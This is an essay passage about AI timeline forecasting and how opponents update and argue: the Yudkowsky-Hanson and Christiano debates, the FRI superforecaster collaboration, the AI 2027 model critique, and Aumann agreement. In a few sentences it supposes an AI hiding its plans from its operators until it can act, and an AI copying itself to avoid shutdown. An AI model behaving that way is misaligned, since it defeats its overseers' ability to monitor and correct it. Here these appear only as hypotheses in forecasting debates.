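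*Is Metaculus slow to update* tested human forecasts for a simpler fault, using a sample of about 1,000 yes-or-no questions on many subjects. Scott Alexander had complained that forecasts on the site drifted slowly in one direction, so anyone could see where they were going. The post found the opposite for most questions. If a forecast rose one day, it tended to fall slightly the next, probably because of random noise. Only the questions with the most forecasters showed some momentum, and the post's author was not fully convinced it was real.

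Several timeline records have part of what the test requires:

- Metaculus has kept the terms of its AGI questions nearly fixed for years, and its date forecasts imply a probability for any deadline. On the stricter question, the chance of success by the end of 2030 was slightly above 50% both in about 2025 and in late 2026. The full series would show how much it moved in between. But the forecast belongs to a changing crowd, so it does not record one person's beliefs.
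- The Forecasting Research Institute asks the same panel of experts the same questions more than once, although it has so far published only one such comparison on AI's impact by 2040.
- Greenblatt's forecast of full automation of AI research by the start of 2029 has both a fixed event and a fixed deadline, but only a few published values.
- The AI Futures Project plans regular updates, but its *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* came out late because the group was busy with other publications, and it has changed its model between rounds.

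None of these provides nearly enough data. Augenblick and Rabin recommend a total movement of at least 3 across all the forecasts in a sample, which would take 300 ten-point changes at 0.01 each. Greenblatt's drop from 25% to 15% and the near-doubling that followed add up to about 0.03. Combining many people's forecasts of AGI by 2030 would help less than it seems, because they all concern one event and respond to the same news, whereas the volunteers in the geopolitical study forecast 291 events. Hundreds of short-range questions about AI would make a better sample, but they would test how people update on benchmarks and revenue, and people may update differently on AGI.

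Noise is another difficulty, and both Cotra and Greenblatt have said that their numbers are unstable. If the figure someone gives varies randomly by about five points from day to day, the noise adds 0.005 of movement to each revision, as much as a real change of seven points would. Augenblick and Rabin point out that the noise may be a fault in the forecaster as well as in the measurement. If a person's actual belief changes with their mood, they are not updating rationally.

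### Too jumpy, too slow, or answering something else

Movement and certainty together give clues about what has gone wrong. The table shows how four habits compare with ideal reasoning from the same evidence, according to a simple model by Augenblick and Rabin. (The last two patterns appear in the long run, and the last also requires a strong bias.)

| Habit | Movement | Gain in certainty |
|---|---|---|
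| Over-reacting to news | Too much | Too much |
| Under-reacting to news | Too little | Too little |
| Forgetting what one knew before | Too much | Too little |
| Favouring what one already believes | Too little | Too much |

Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2021), in *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, found that people changed their views too much after weak evidence and too little after strong evidence, both in an experiment and in data from betting and financial markets. If AI forecasters do the same, they will make too much of each new model and too little of the rare result that should change their minds. The disappointment over GPT-5 and the slow response to the first signs that AI was speeding up AI research would both fit this pattern, but these examples were chosen after the fact, so they don't test it.

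The AI Futures Project's April 2026 update is subtitled "We told you we'd be updating in both directions!" on its website. That answers the suspicion that forecasters only ever revise their timelines in one direction, but they can revise in both directions and still move too far each time.

Some revisions don't reflect new information. Cotra's 2022 revision, for example, came partly from lowering the bar for transformative AI, so her old and new dates were for different events. Putting both in one series would make her look more changeable than she was. The test can't detect this, so whoever compiles the record has to check for it first.

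Correcting a model is a more awkward case, because the event stays the same. A perfect reasoner would already have allowed for every possible mistake, so finding one would cause no foreseeable shift, but real people can't do that. Carlsmith describes someone who is pressed for the chance that the next president will be a potato, says one in 10^50, and then changes it to one in 10^40. Under the averaging rule, this person should have been almost certain never to make such a change, yet they only thought a little longer. Carlsmith advises anyone who finds that an old estimate was simply wrong to say "oops" and use the better one, without holding back to look consistent.

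Forecasters can allow for mistakes they haven't found, as Lifland did when he set his own date later than his model's. In December 2025, the AI Futures Project's corrections moved its model's date by years. A group that has just made corrections that large should expect to find more errors and give a wide range of dates, even if its latest model gives a narrow one.

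## What happened when opponents tried to argue a dispute out?

Forecasters can allow for mistakes they haven't found, but opponents are often better at finding them. Since 2008, people with opposing views about AI have argued in public, sometimes for weeks. They corrected some errors and often agreed on more than they had expected, but hardly anyone changed sides.

### Hanson and Yudkowsky

In 2008, Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson argued about takeoff in a series of posts on a blog they both wrote for. Yudkowsky expected "a fast, local increase in capability", in which one AI would pull far ahead of everything else within weeks or even hours. Hanson expected useful AI to consist of many separate skills and pieces of knowledge, which companies all over the world would develop and trade, so nobody could get far ahead of the rest.

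The economy had grown much faster after the start of farming and again after industrialisation, and Hanson thought another such change might make it double within weeks or months. His debate with Yudkowsky therefore narrowed to whether the growth would be local, meaning concentrated in a single AI project rather than spread across the economy. They argued about it again in person in 2011, and neither persuaded the other.

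Yudkowsky and Hanson each found support for his own view in deep learning. In 2017 DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero learned Go by playing against itself, and within days it surpassed the program that had beaten one of the world's best players. Yudkowsky counted this in his favour because one company had done it with a simple method and no human games. Hanson replied that computer science had long produced simple, general tools that beat people at particular tasks, and that none had suddenly led to AGI.

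Language models partly fit both views. One general method has produced a huge range of abilities, which is closer to what Yudkowsky expected. But the models learned from an enormous amount of human writing, cost billions of dollars, and come from several companies that are only months apart, which is closer to Hanson's view. Yudkowsky wrote in 2021 that events had supported his view more than Hanson's. Neither had to concede, because neither had said beforehand which view a system like GPT-3 would support, and both can say that the takeoff they argued about has not happened yet.

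Readers no longer agree on what "fast" meant in Yudkowsky's old claim that AI would pass quickly through the human range. In a later LessWrong discussion, someone defended the claim by saying that AI could barely reason in late 2024 and won olympiad gold eight months later. A former employee of Yudkowsky's institute answered that people there had expected AI to go from almost useless to overpowering humanity within days, weeks or months, and that many of their other predictions made sense only at that speed.

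Another participant quoted an old illustration by Scott Alexander, in which an AI is as smart as a cow on 1 January and by 1 February has proved the Riemann hypothesis and started building a ring around the sun. Nobody is building such a ring. Mathematicians now have an AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis, but AI took years to get that far.

### Yudkowsky and Christiano look for a bet

Christiano tried to replace words like "fast" with a testable claim. In a 2018 essay, he predicted that world output would double over some complete four-year period (growth of about 19% a year) before it first doubled within a single year (growth of 100%). In a transcript by Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021), Yudkowsky answers the essay passage by passage.

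Yudkowsky expected no such four-year period. In his main scenario, the economy would grow by about 5% a year until AI killed everyone. He thought regulation would keep most AI out of the growth statistics, just as it delayed vaccines that scientists could already design in a day.

Christiano's main argument was that a slightly less intelligent AI would come before an incredibly intelligent one and would have almost as much effect on the world. Yudkowsky thought this confused technology with impact. He said chimpanzees have at least 95% of the human brain's machinery but far less than 10% of humanity's effect on the world. He also argued that an AI that could hide 95% of its plans from its operators would wait, while one that could hide all of them would act.

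Christiano had already answered the point about chimpanzees by arguing that evolution had not selected them for usefulness, whereas engineers work on usefulness directly and so should improve it more smoothly. Yudkowsky replied that the human case still shows that a small change in design can open up many abilities at once. They agreed on the facts about chimpanzees but not on whether AI development would resemble evolution in this respect.

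Christiano then offered to bet on any topic in AI, science or technology. Yudkowsky described his own view as "business as usual until the world starts to end sharply" and Christiano's as smooth growth until the world ends smoothly. Both therefore expected most trends to continue for the next few years. They went through several subjects:

| Subject | Christiano | Yudkowsky |
|---|---|---|
| Machine translation | Worth about $100 million a year, and growing nearer to twofold than tenfold each year | A jump in use was possible, but perhaps without large profits |
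| Romantic chatbots | The technology would change first and society afterwards | Would not be surprised by a jump; they might already earn $1 billion a year in China |
| AI profits | Nearly all would come from areas that were already almost as profitable | Cared much less about where the money was |
| Olympiad gold by the end of 2025 | Under 4% at first | At least 16% |

Only the dispute in the last row led to a bet. In the others, Yudkowsky said he would not be surprised by a jump but gave no probability, so Christiano had nothing to bet against. Christiano wanted him to say something like "20%" where Christiano would say 5%. Yudkowsky thought that someone who expected a more predictable future should publish his own forecasts for the next five years and get credit for them. Christiano answered that his predictions all felt boring, and that the person with the bold view should go first.

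A few more bets could have told onlookers a good deal. Christiano gave the example of eight independent events to which he assigned 4% each and Yudkowsky 12%. If none of them happened, the odds would shift towards Christiano by a factor of

(0.96 / 0.88)^8 ≈ 2.0

If exactly one happened, they would shift towards Yudkowsky by

(0.12 / 0.04) × (0.88 / 0.96)^7 ≈ 1.6

Yudkowsky won the olympiad bet, but that has not settled who was right overall. A commenter who later reread part of the discussion thought Christiano looked mildly better. Christiano had expected large revenue and investment before AGI and fairly smooth improvement in coding, though he had been wrong about the chip company Nvidia. The commenter admitted the comparison was hard because Yudkowsky had mostly avoided confident predictions. It is reasonable to conclude that more of Christiano's predictions came true, but this hardly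 counts against Yudkowsky, whose view did not rule out large revenue. Christiano's original test is still undecided because the economy has not started to double in either four years or one.

### Eight weeks with superforecasters

In 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute organised an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to find out what divides them. The institute's 2024 report, *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes how 22 people spent eight weeks reading, forecasting and talking by text and video. The question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning human extinction or a collapse from which civilisation does not recover.

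| | Sceptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Members | 9 superforecasters, 2 domain experts | 11 domain experts |
| Median time spent | 80 hours | 31 hours |
| Catastrophe by 2100, before | 0.10% | 25% |
| Catastrophe by 2100, after | 0.12% | 20% |
| Powerful AI by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
| AI displaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |
| Severe harm from AI within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |

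The groups hardly moved towards each other, and some of the movement had nothing to do with the discussion. Six of the concerned participants lowered their estimates, and three of them said they did so because politicians and the public had begun to pay attention to AI risk after the release of GPT-4.

Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding does not explain the result. The researchers asked both groups for cruxes, questions that would be settled by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would find that an AI could copy itself and avoid being shut down. The researchers expected the answer to narrow a typical gap from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5.

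The sceptics distrusted long theoretical arguments and wanted concrete evidence of danger, so their other leading cruxes were about deadly new technologies and AI that demonstrably sought power. The concerned group's leading cruxes were mostly about alignment, the problem of getting AI to do what people intend. Progress in many AI capabilities and AI's near-term economic effects were weak cruxes for both groups, although most public bets and forecasting contests are about them.

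Another informative crux was whether people's own peers would change their minds by 2030. The researchers think this is mainly because a trusted colleague's change of mind would signal important new evidence. That is sensible for each person, but if everyone waits for a colleague to change their mind first, a group can keep the same view for a long time.

Different expectations for the decades and centuries after 2030 explained more of the gap than different expectations for 2030, which explained little. Both groups thought AI would very probably exceed humans in over 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100, but they disagreed by 405 years about when it would displace humans as the main force in the world. They came close to agreeing about the risk of a wider range of harms over a thousand years. They therefore differed much less about whether powerful AI would arrive this century than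 about how fast things would change afterwards.

Small changes of mind are common in adversarial collaborations. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* surveyed scholars who had completed one. About 34% reported that somebody had updated their beliefs, 24% said nobody had, and 41% said it was complicated. Scholars who disagree about an existing effect can often run an experiment together, but nobody can run an experiment now on what will happen in 2100.

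The disagreement is at least one that evidence could eventually settle. *Why They Disagree* (2025) analysed the arguments that optimists and pessimists about AI made on a popular podcast. Like the institute, it concluded that the two sides differed mainly about causes and forecasts, and much less about morality.

### A physicist checks the AI 2027 model

The most productive of these arguments was about 300 lines of computer code. In June 2025 the pseudonymous physicist titotal, in *A deep critique of AI 2027’s bad timeline models*, went through the model that the scenario's authors had used to forecast a superhuman coder. It gave about a 40% probability to a "superexponential" curve, on which METR's time horizon doubles in 4.5 months and each later doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. The time needed for infinitely many doublings is then

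4.5 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + …) = 4.5 / (1 − 0.9) = 45 months

The horizon becomes infinite after 45 months, whatever its starting value. When a reader changed that value from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds, the most likely date for a superhuman coder was still mid-2026.

AI Futures Project's *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model*, published that December, defends the curve. In the group's model, the speed of each doubling depends on how capable the AI already is. Anyone who lowers the starting horizon should therefore also lengthen the first doubling time, because the earlier, slower doublings are still to come. Going from 15 nanoseconds to 15 minutes takes about 36 doublings. If each takes longer than the next by the same proportion, they add roughly 160 years, which removes the absurdity. The defence is sound, but it does not show that doublings get easier.

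Other criticisms held up better. titotal ran the model backwards and found it implied that AI progress in 2025 was 66% faster than in 2022, whereas one of the model's builders had estimated that AI tools made algorithmic progress only 3–30% faster. The group found a bug in the code, and fixing it moved the model's median later by nine months. Lifland also agreed that a curve the group had shown on its website and social media did not represent the model's output.

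The critic, titotal, also made a mistake. A second version of the model was supposed to start from scores on the RE-Bench research benchmark, but its code used the forecasters' own guesses instead of the fitted curve. titotal first called the write-up's account of this a clear falsehood, then found the guesses in one of the write-up's tables and apologised, but still thought the write-up was misleading.

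The AI Futures Project paid two critics, titotal and Peter Johnson, $500 each. Their corrections, along with a few small fixes by the group, moved the median for the time-horizon version from August 2027 to November 2029, using Lifland's settings. The chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to about 30%. In its first reply in June, the group had said the criticism would not move its overall median much, but it later edited the reply to say a significant change was plausible.

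The two sides moved further apart on the curve itself. titotal saw no justification for giving it a probability of about 40%, while the AI Futures Project decided that its original figure of 45% had been too low. The project argued that an AI better than people at coding tasks of every length would have an infinite horizon, so growth must become faster than exponential at some point.

titotal and Lifland also disagreed about whether to publish such models. titotal showed six curves that arguably fitted METR's data and predicted a superhuman coder anywhere from within a year to never, but declined to offer a rival forecast, saying it would only encourage overconfidence. Lifland answered that people can't avoid making a forecast, since someone who chooses law school while ignoring AGI is in effect assuming that it is far away. According to *Analyzing A Critique Of The AI 2027 Timeline Forecasts*,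 much of the dispute was about how closely a model has to match past data, and titotal sometimes demanded too close a match.

Later data have ruled out very little. The 80% horizon rose from 15 minutes in early 2025 to 3 hours 6 minutes in METR's May 2026 report, doubling about every four months. That is too fast for the curve that continued METR's original seven-month doubling. But it fits both a new, faster exponential and the early part of a curve that reaches infinity in finite time, and these two curves imply dates for the superhuman coder that are years apart.

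### Common ground with AI as Normal Technology

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor published the essay *AI as Normal Technology* in the same month as AI 2027. They expected AI to change the economy gradually, as electricity and the internet did. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputed six of the essay's claims, including that AI progress has strict speed limits and that advanced AI will spread slowly.

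Kapoor and Thomas Larsen, one of the AI 2027 authors, then attended a two-day workshop in July 2025 at which participants looked for strongly held disagreements about the near future. To everyone's surprise, they found none. Nicholas Carlini, an AI researcher who had also been there, drafted a joint statement, and both groups of authors revised it until they could sign it. Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* lists eleven points of agreement, including these:

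- AI will behave like a normal technology until "strong AGI" exists, meaning AI that can learn, adapt and work independently at least as well as top humans.
- If strong AGI arrives within the next decade, the result will not be normal at all.
- AI may beat human experts on nearly all existing benchmarks by 2027 or 2028.
- At the end of 2029, AI may still be unable to book a flight reliably on an ordinary website.
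- Strong AGI will probably not arrive before 2029.

The first two points are partly true by definition, since an AI that matches top humans at everything could hardly be an ordinary tool. But in the second, Narayanan and Kapoor also accept that strong AGI within a decade would mean their view had failed or was no longer useful.

The main remaining disagreement was about where strong AGI would come from. AI 2027 predicted that AI companies would automate their own research and then improve AI very quickly. Narayanan and Kapoor thought no company could build strong AGI in a laboratory, because it would need feedback from real-world use, which takes time. The two sides also disagreed about how far benchmark scores overstate usefulness. Narayanan and Kapoor expected people to remain better than the best AI at many jobs for at least 50 years.

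Part of this agreement lasted only about a year. Both sides had expected that AI would still be unable to discover new science independently in early 2029. By the autumn of 2026, OpenAI's internal model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, though whether mathematics counts as science here is debatable. Both sides had also forecast that strong AGI would probably not come before 2029. In November 2026, Lifland and his colleagues estimated the chance that AI would beat top experts at virtually everything before 2028, assuming no deliberate slowdown. Their estimates ranged from 35% to 65%, so at least one of them must have abandoned the earlier forecast. If Narayanan and Kapoor have not moved nearly as far, the two sides now have the strong near-term disagreement that they could not find at the workshop.

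### Two conversations

In a 2025 podcast conversation, Erdil and Barnett disagreed about when American economic growth would exceed 5% a year, their measure of AI's arrival. According to a second-hand summary, Erdil expected this in 30 to 35 years and Barnett in 10 to 15. Both accepted that AI was very good at mathematics and poor at carrying out ordinary plans, but they drew different conclusions from this.

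Erdil's evidence included two small puzzles. In one, a password is in one of 16 numbered files, and the AI learns that whenever a file is empty, all the lower-numbered ones are empty too. The password must therefore be in the last file, but language models opened files at random. In the other, the password is equally likely to be in any of ten files. Finding it earns $3, and opening each file costs $1. Searching until the password is found costs $5.50 on average, so a sensible player wouldn't start, but the models played and lost money. Erdil thought these failures showed a deep gap in common sense. Barnett had watched AI get stuck in similar loops when using a web browser, and thought more training might fix this within a few years.

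They also disagreed about how many obstacles remained. Barnett argued that AI had mastered games, language and mathematics within about a decade, leaving perhaps one or two big areas. Erdil answered that computing power had grown about a billionfold in that time, and that if it grew only another thousandfold by 2030, AI might master just one more area. Erdil added that past successes had usually revealed new difficulties.

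Barnett then asked why Erdil, who kept shortening his timeline, did not go straight to a much shorter one. Erdil said he had started at around 200 years and had already shortened it a lot. Company revenue and AI's progress in mathematics had exceeded his expectations, but AI's ability to act sensibly in the world had not. His answer is consistent, because being surprised by progress in mathematics need not mean he should expect more surprises in other areas. By the end, they understood their disagreement better but still did not agree on when AI would transform growth.

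The other conversation, *Do confident short timelines make sense?*, was a debate between Tsvi and his friend Abram, who gave roughly a 50% chance that AI would be rapidly improving itself without limit by 2029. Abram said his dates had depended heavily on whom he had talked to most recently. His median for superintelligence was decades away after talking to Tsvi and less than ten years away after talking to Kokotajlo. He took part partly to find out whether his current view would hold up in an argument.

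Tsvi thought the case for short timelines was missing a step. AI can do more tasks every year, but he considered it still poor at truly new ones, and he asked why more of the same research would fix that. Abram first observed that successive models had written like primary-school, secondary-school and then university students, and said it would be odd for progress to stop at the human level. Tsvi replied that the models learned from human writing, so stopping there would not be odd. Abram accepted that this defeated his argument as he had stated it.

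He offered a better one. Companies had twice changed their training methods when the old ones were reaching their limits. The latest change was to reward models for answers that a computer can check, and such methods need not stop at the human level. He agreed that current models were weak at new tasks and needed far more data than people do, but he did not think these limits were fundamental. Researchers had matched GPT-2's command of language with models trained on about as much text as a person encounters. He also thought AI might become good enough at research to speed up its own development even if it kept some weaknesses.

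One of the weaknesses that both men accepted in 2025 has since shrunk. Abram had complained that when he asked a model for a new proof, it usually assumed what it was supposed to prove, and that newer models only made the error harder to spot. The 2026 proofs don't have this error. But Tsvi was asking whether AI can come up with its own concepts, as children do when they learn what a chair is, and neither man proposed a test for that.

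### What had Open Philanthropy believed?

Opponents can also disagree about the past. In 2025 Yudkowsky publicly asked people to contradict his account of Open Philanthropy, which had funded much of the work on AI risk. He said that before ChatGPT, the organisation's prevailing view was that AI was more than 30 years away and had less than a 10% chance of ruining the world. He asked whether Open Philanthropy had ever let anyone who thought AI would come sooner or be more dangerous direct large sums of money, or had ever used its reputation to promote such views.

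Several people who had worked there or knew it well said his account was wrong about the money. One believed most of its AI safety funding had gone to work aimed at shorter timelines and higher risk than that, partly because many staff held those views and partly because they thought they could do more good if those views were right. An engineer who had worked on Davidson's fast-takeoff model said its basic argument existed by December 2021, a year before ChatGPT.

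Yudkowsky bases his case on what Open Philanthropy did in public. It had sponsored and cited Cotra's report, which gave a median forecast of about 2050. He had published a long attack on the report's method, and he thought the attack had roughly no effect. He said that when Open Philanthropy held a contest for arguments that might change its mind, all the money went to people who argued for longer timelines and lower risk. The organisation's staff later moved toward shorter timelines and higher risk.

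Yudkowsky also suspected that the superforecasters had picked up on what the funder wanted to hear. A critic replied that they had been far more sceptical than Open Philanthropy. Cotra's report had forecast a $1 billion training run by 2025, whereas in 2022 the superforecasters expected the largest run of 2030 to cost $100 million. He suggested that the funder might have signalled that it wanted exactly this kind of disagreement. That explanation is hard to test, because it would fit almost any forecast the superforecasters could have made.

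Others questioned whether Yudkowsky had done any better than Cotra. Soon after ChatGPT came out, he had written that a child conceived then might have a fair chance of living to reach kindergarten. One commenter took this as a median of late 2028 for AI killing everyone, and thought it might prove as wrong as Cotra's 2050. Yudkowsky said his real answer to Cotra had been that nobody knew, and that admitting this was better than "saying a bunch of wrong stuff". But he had also told her that if he had to pick a direction, he would say her timelines were too long.

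The two sides were partly answering different questions. The replies are good evidence that people with shorter timelines influenced grants, but weaker evidence that Open Philanthropy promoted such views, since Davidson's finished report appeared only after ChatGPT. One participant recalled a private talk in 2018 by two people close to the organisation who took short timelines seriously but insisted on confidentiality, because they feared attracting people who would see AI's importance but not its danger. If that was typical, insiders could remember the organisation worrying about short timelines even though it seemed unworried to outsiders.

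### Why the disputes drifted

Part of the trouble was that opponents used the same words in different senses. The AI Futures Project found that some critics took "time horizon" to measure how intrinsically hard a task is, for example by its number of steps. On that reading, an infinite horizon sounds absurd because some task will always be too hard. The group meant the time people need for a task, so an AI only has to succeed often enough at tasks of every length that people can do to have an infinite horizon. Opponents also disagreed about what counts as a "track record". A sceptic insisted on numerical forecasts ("Log score or it didn't happen"), while Yudkowsky's defenders wanted to count broad predictions that had come true.

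A bigger obstacle was that opponents made similar near-term predictions. Yudkowsky and Christiano both expected ordinary trends to continue for a while, and *AI 2027* and *AI as Normal Technology* predicted the same. The disagreements are about what happens once AI can do its own research, so events before then can hardly settle them. A side may also have good reasons for being vague. Yudkowsky thought jumps were possible in many places but didn't know where, which is hard to turn into a bet.

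People also lost faith in their measures once AI did well on them. After a model did well on the MATH benchmark, Barnett decided that the benchmark was easy. In the summer of 2026, Lifland and colleagues stopped relying mainly on time horizons, which had featured in their best-known chart, because they could not say what horizon would mean that AI had automated coding. When AI 2027 turned out to have overestimated how many Americans would name AI as an important problem, they similarly wondered whether they had chosen the wrong survey question. These doubts may be justified, but they leave an opponent who has just won on the old measure with little credit. Narayanan and Kapoor avoided this by saying in advance that high benchmark scores would not change their minds, although fewer results could then persuade them.

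Finally, nobody was responsible for settling most of these disputes. The person who thought Christiano looked slightly better than Yudkowsky hoped somebody would grade the old predictions properly, including those from the debate with Hanson. The AI 2027 team and their opponents promised to keep working on measures that would distinguish between their two futures, but named no judge and no deadline. The argument over the AI 2027 model got further because anyone could run the code and the team had offered to pay people who found mistakes. The Forecasting Research Institute's collaboration does have a deadline, since most of its questions resolve in 2030.

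## Which practices would help these disagreements converge?

Most of these arguments ended with people who understood each other and still disagreed. Aumann's agreement theorem rules that out for ideally rational people, and its assumptions suggest what would have to change for the two sides to agree.

### The theorem against agreeing to disagree

In *Agreeing to Disagree* (1976), the game theorist Robert Aumann proved that if two people have the same priors, and their probabilities for an event are common knowledge, those probabilities must be equal. A prior is what someone would believe before getting any evidence of their own. Something is common knowledge between two people if both know it, both know that both know it, and so on.

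Cowen and Hanson (2004), in *Are Disagreements Honest?*, give the example of two witnesses, John and Mary, who see a car speed away. John thinks it was an old Ford, and Mary thinks it was a newer Chevy. If Mary thinks John is honest and that she would believe what he believes given the same evidence, his opinion is evidence of things he saw and she missed. She has no reason to favour her own glimpse just because it was hers. If one of them has better eyesight, both should give that person's view more weight.

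Suppose John and Mary trade estimates until neither changes, ending with John saying the car is six years old and Mary saying three. If John then forgot his own evidence and knew only that the conversation had ended this way, his estimate would still be six, because it is six in every situation consistent with that ending. If Mary forgot hers too, her estimate would still be three for the same reason. But they would then know exactly the same things, and people with the same priors who know the same things can't have different estimates, so the conversation could not have ended there.

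The conversation need not be long either. Aaronson showed in *The Complexity of Agreement* that two such people can very probably get within ε of each other by exchanging on the order of 1/ε² bits, however much each of them knows. For a gap of 5 percentage points, that is 400 bits, or about fifty typed characters. Even if the true figure were a hundred times larger, it would fit on a couple of pages. The sceptics and concerned experts who spent eight weeks arguing about AI risk in 2023 exchanged far more than that, so lack of time was not why they failed to agree.

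Cowen and Hanson also describe a test of whether an exchange is rational. Mary shouldn't be able to predict whether John's next estimate will be above or below the one she has just given, because he should already have taken hers into account. People who argue about timelines routinely fail this test. For example, Erdil could safely predict that Kokotajlo's next date would be earlier than the one Erdil had just given.

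### Which assumptions fail

Most of the theorem's assumptions can be loosened without changing its conclusion much. For example, if John and Mary think there is a small chance that one of them is lying or has misheard, they can disagree, but only slightly. Cowen and Hanson identify common priors as the key assumption.

In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues report that the sceptics in the 2023 collaboration tended to assume that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group started from the observation that less intelligent species often die out when a more intelligent one arrives. Next year's benchmark scores will not show which starting point is better.

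Hanson (2006), in *Uncommon Priors Require Origin Disputes*, argued that rational people with different priors must also disagree about where those priors came from. If Mary thinks she could just as easily have ended up with John's prior, she has no reason to trust her own more. It is therefore fair to ask how someone came by their timeline, rather than treat the difference as a matter of taste. Lifland tried to answer that question by raising doubts about who goes into AI safety. Cotra did so by raising doubts about her friends' influence, though she did not know how large a correction to make.

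Cowen and Hanson think most disagreements persist because people believe, without good evidence, that they reason better than others. They cite a survey in which 94% of university professors thought they were better at their jobs than their average colleague. They call the resulting disagreements dishonest because people condemn such self-flattery in everyone else. That label seems too harsh for disagreements over AI timelines, because someone can have good evidence of being the better forecaster, such as a record of scored predictions. However, few people in these disputes have such a record.

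Participants also lack common knowledge of each other's opinions, because many never state a probability. LeCun has given rough dates without odds, and Yudkowsky declined to put numbers on most of the subjects Christiano proposed. Some opinions are also private. In April 2026 the AI Futures Project reported that researchers it respected at AI companies were standing by their early dates "both in public and in private discussions". It counted this as slight evidence for short timelines, but its readers had no access to the private discussions.

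### What is a crux worth?

Opponents with different priors can still look for events that would bring them closer. Suppose A gives some claim a 60% chance and B gives it 10%. A also gives event E a 50% chance of happening in the next year, and B gives it 10%. The first three rows of the table show their estimates of the claim now and after they learn about E. The last two rows show the averages that each of them should expect beforehand.

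| | A's estimate | B's estimate | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 60% | 10% | 50 |
| If E happens | 70% | 40% | 30 |
| If E does not happen | 50% | 6.7% | 43.3 |
| Average, by A's odds on E | 60% | 23.3% | 36.7 |
| Average, by B's odds on E | 52% | 10% | 42 |

The gap shrinks whatever happens, so E is well worth watching. But A expects it to narrow by 13.3 points and B expects only 8. Each also expects the other to do all the moving, since a rational person can't expect their own estimate to change on average. For A, the calculation is

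expected narrowing = (A's chance of E − B's chance of E) × (B's estimate if E happens − B's estimate if not)

= (0.5 − 0.1) × (40 − 6.7) ≈ 13.3 points

B's figure uses the change in A's estimate instead: 0.4 × (70 − 50) = 8 points.

The first bracket explains much of why timeline disputes drift. If A and B both gave E a 30% chance, the bracket would be zero, and neither could expect their disagreement to narrow on average, however much E mattered to both. A useful crux must therefore be an event to which opponents already give different odds, but people with long and short timelines often expect much the same from the next year or two. The best crux that Rosenberg and colleagues found would close only about 5% of the gap between a typical sceptic and a typical concerned participant.

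Some events can be expected to widen a disagreement, and Rosenberg and colleagues call these divergent cruxes. They can still be very informative for one side. In one example, a person puts the risk of catastrophe at 25% and finds a question with a 20% chance of a reassuring answer. That answer would lower their estimate to 6.2%, and any other answer would raise it to 29.7%. The person should want to know the answer even if no opponent cares about it.

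People may also be poor at naming their own cruxes. Nobody seems to have tested this on timeline forecasters, but Reber, Reber and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Anticipate Their Cruxes?*, tested language models. They asked models which factual questions would divide their forecasts of basketball games and news events, then generated many forecasts and compared them in pairs. For a game between Iowa State and Kentucky, one predicted crux was whether free throws would be decisive, but the forecasts actually divided over things like how many turnovers Iowa State had forced in an earlier game. Overall, the predicted cruxes matched the real ones less often than a random shuffle would have. People may be better at this than language models, but it still takes little effort for opponents to write out their full reasoning separately and then look for the points on which it differs.

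### Before the result is in

Forecasters can state in advance how much a result would change their timelines, as Christiano did for the olympiad. This takes perhaps an hour, needs no opponent, and makes it harder to decide afterwards that a surprising result was unimportant. The update can still be wrong. Greenblatt had argued beforehand that 2025 might bring very fast progress, and when it didn't, he moved his timelines in what turned out to be the wrong direction.

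A fixed schedule for updates also leads forecasters to record when the news hasn't changed their forecasts. In August 2026 Lifland and colleagues published a forecast that had hardly changed, which someone without a schedule might not have bothered to do. Their update came out late, so keeping to a schedule is hard even for full-time forecasters.

Some evidence links frequent revision to accuracy. *Exposure to Similar vs. Diverse Perspectives in Forecasting Tournaments* (Chen, 2023) cites research in which the most accurate forecasters made frequent, small updates, while less accurate ones stuck with their first judgment or made rare, large changes. But good forecasters may just follow the news more closely, in which case revising on a schedule would not make others more accurate. A schedule also does little for convergence if only one side keeps it. It would be more useful for opponents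 to answer the same question on the same day, as LEAP panel members do.

Onlookers can learn more from many small bets than from one large one. Suppose two people bet on a series of independent events. The first gives each event a 60% chance, the second gives it 40%, and the first is right. Each result shifts an onlooker's odds on who is right by a factor of 1.5, towards the first person if the event happens and towards the second if it doesn't. On average, five bets produce a net shift of one such factor towards the first person. For an onlooker who starts at even odds, reaching ten to one takes 5.7 of these shifts, or about 28 bets. After a single bet, the same onlooker would give the first person a 60% or 40% chance of being right.

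The main drawback of bets is the effort of negotiating them. Christiano and Yudkowsky discussed several subjects and agreed on one bet. Bets also require questions on which the two sides differ, and these are scarce. Rosenberg and colleagues found that in the 2022 tournament that preceded their collaboration, experts and superforecasters often agreed about AI in the short term while disagreeing about extinction. A long series of bets on benchmark scores would then show who is better at forecasting benchmarks, but an opponent could reasonably say that the real disagreement was about something else.

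### When the result is arguable

Naming a judge matters because losers can otherwise use the excuses that Tetlock collected, such as being right but early. Vague wording also lets them avoid admitting they were wrong. According to *Forecasting tournaments* (2014), "might happen" can mean anything from 10% to 90% depending on context.

The State of AI Report, an annual review of the field, judges its own forecasts, and its *AI predictions for 2027* (2026) shows how lenient that can be. It gives a verdict of "Partial" to a prediction that the authorities would investigate a media company for misusing generative AI in the 2024 American election, with the explanation "Not yet, but there's still time." One of its nine predictions for the coming year reads, in full, "AGI 2027", which would be hard for anyone to judge because it doesn't say what would count as AGI.

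Even carefully drafted criteria can be unclear. When the Forecasting Research Institute announced the results of its collaboration, a reader could not tell how hard it would be to meet the criteria for one of the questions, because one possible criterion involved breaking into secured private computing clusters, which the reader thought much harder than the rest. A judge with power to decide by the purpose of the question could have settled this in a sentence. It would help if both sides wrote down that purpose at the start and agreed that the judge may cancel the bet if the purpose doesn't decide the case. The drawback is that each side has to trust somebody else's discretion, and people who agree on a date for a panel often put off choosing its members.

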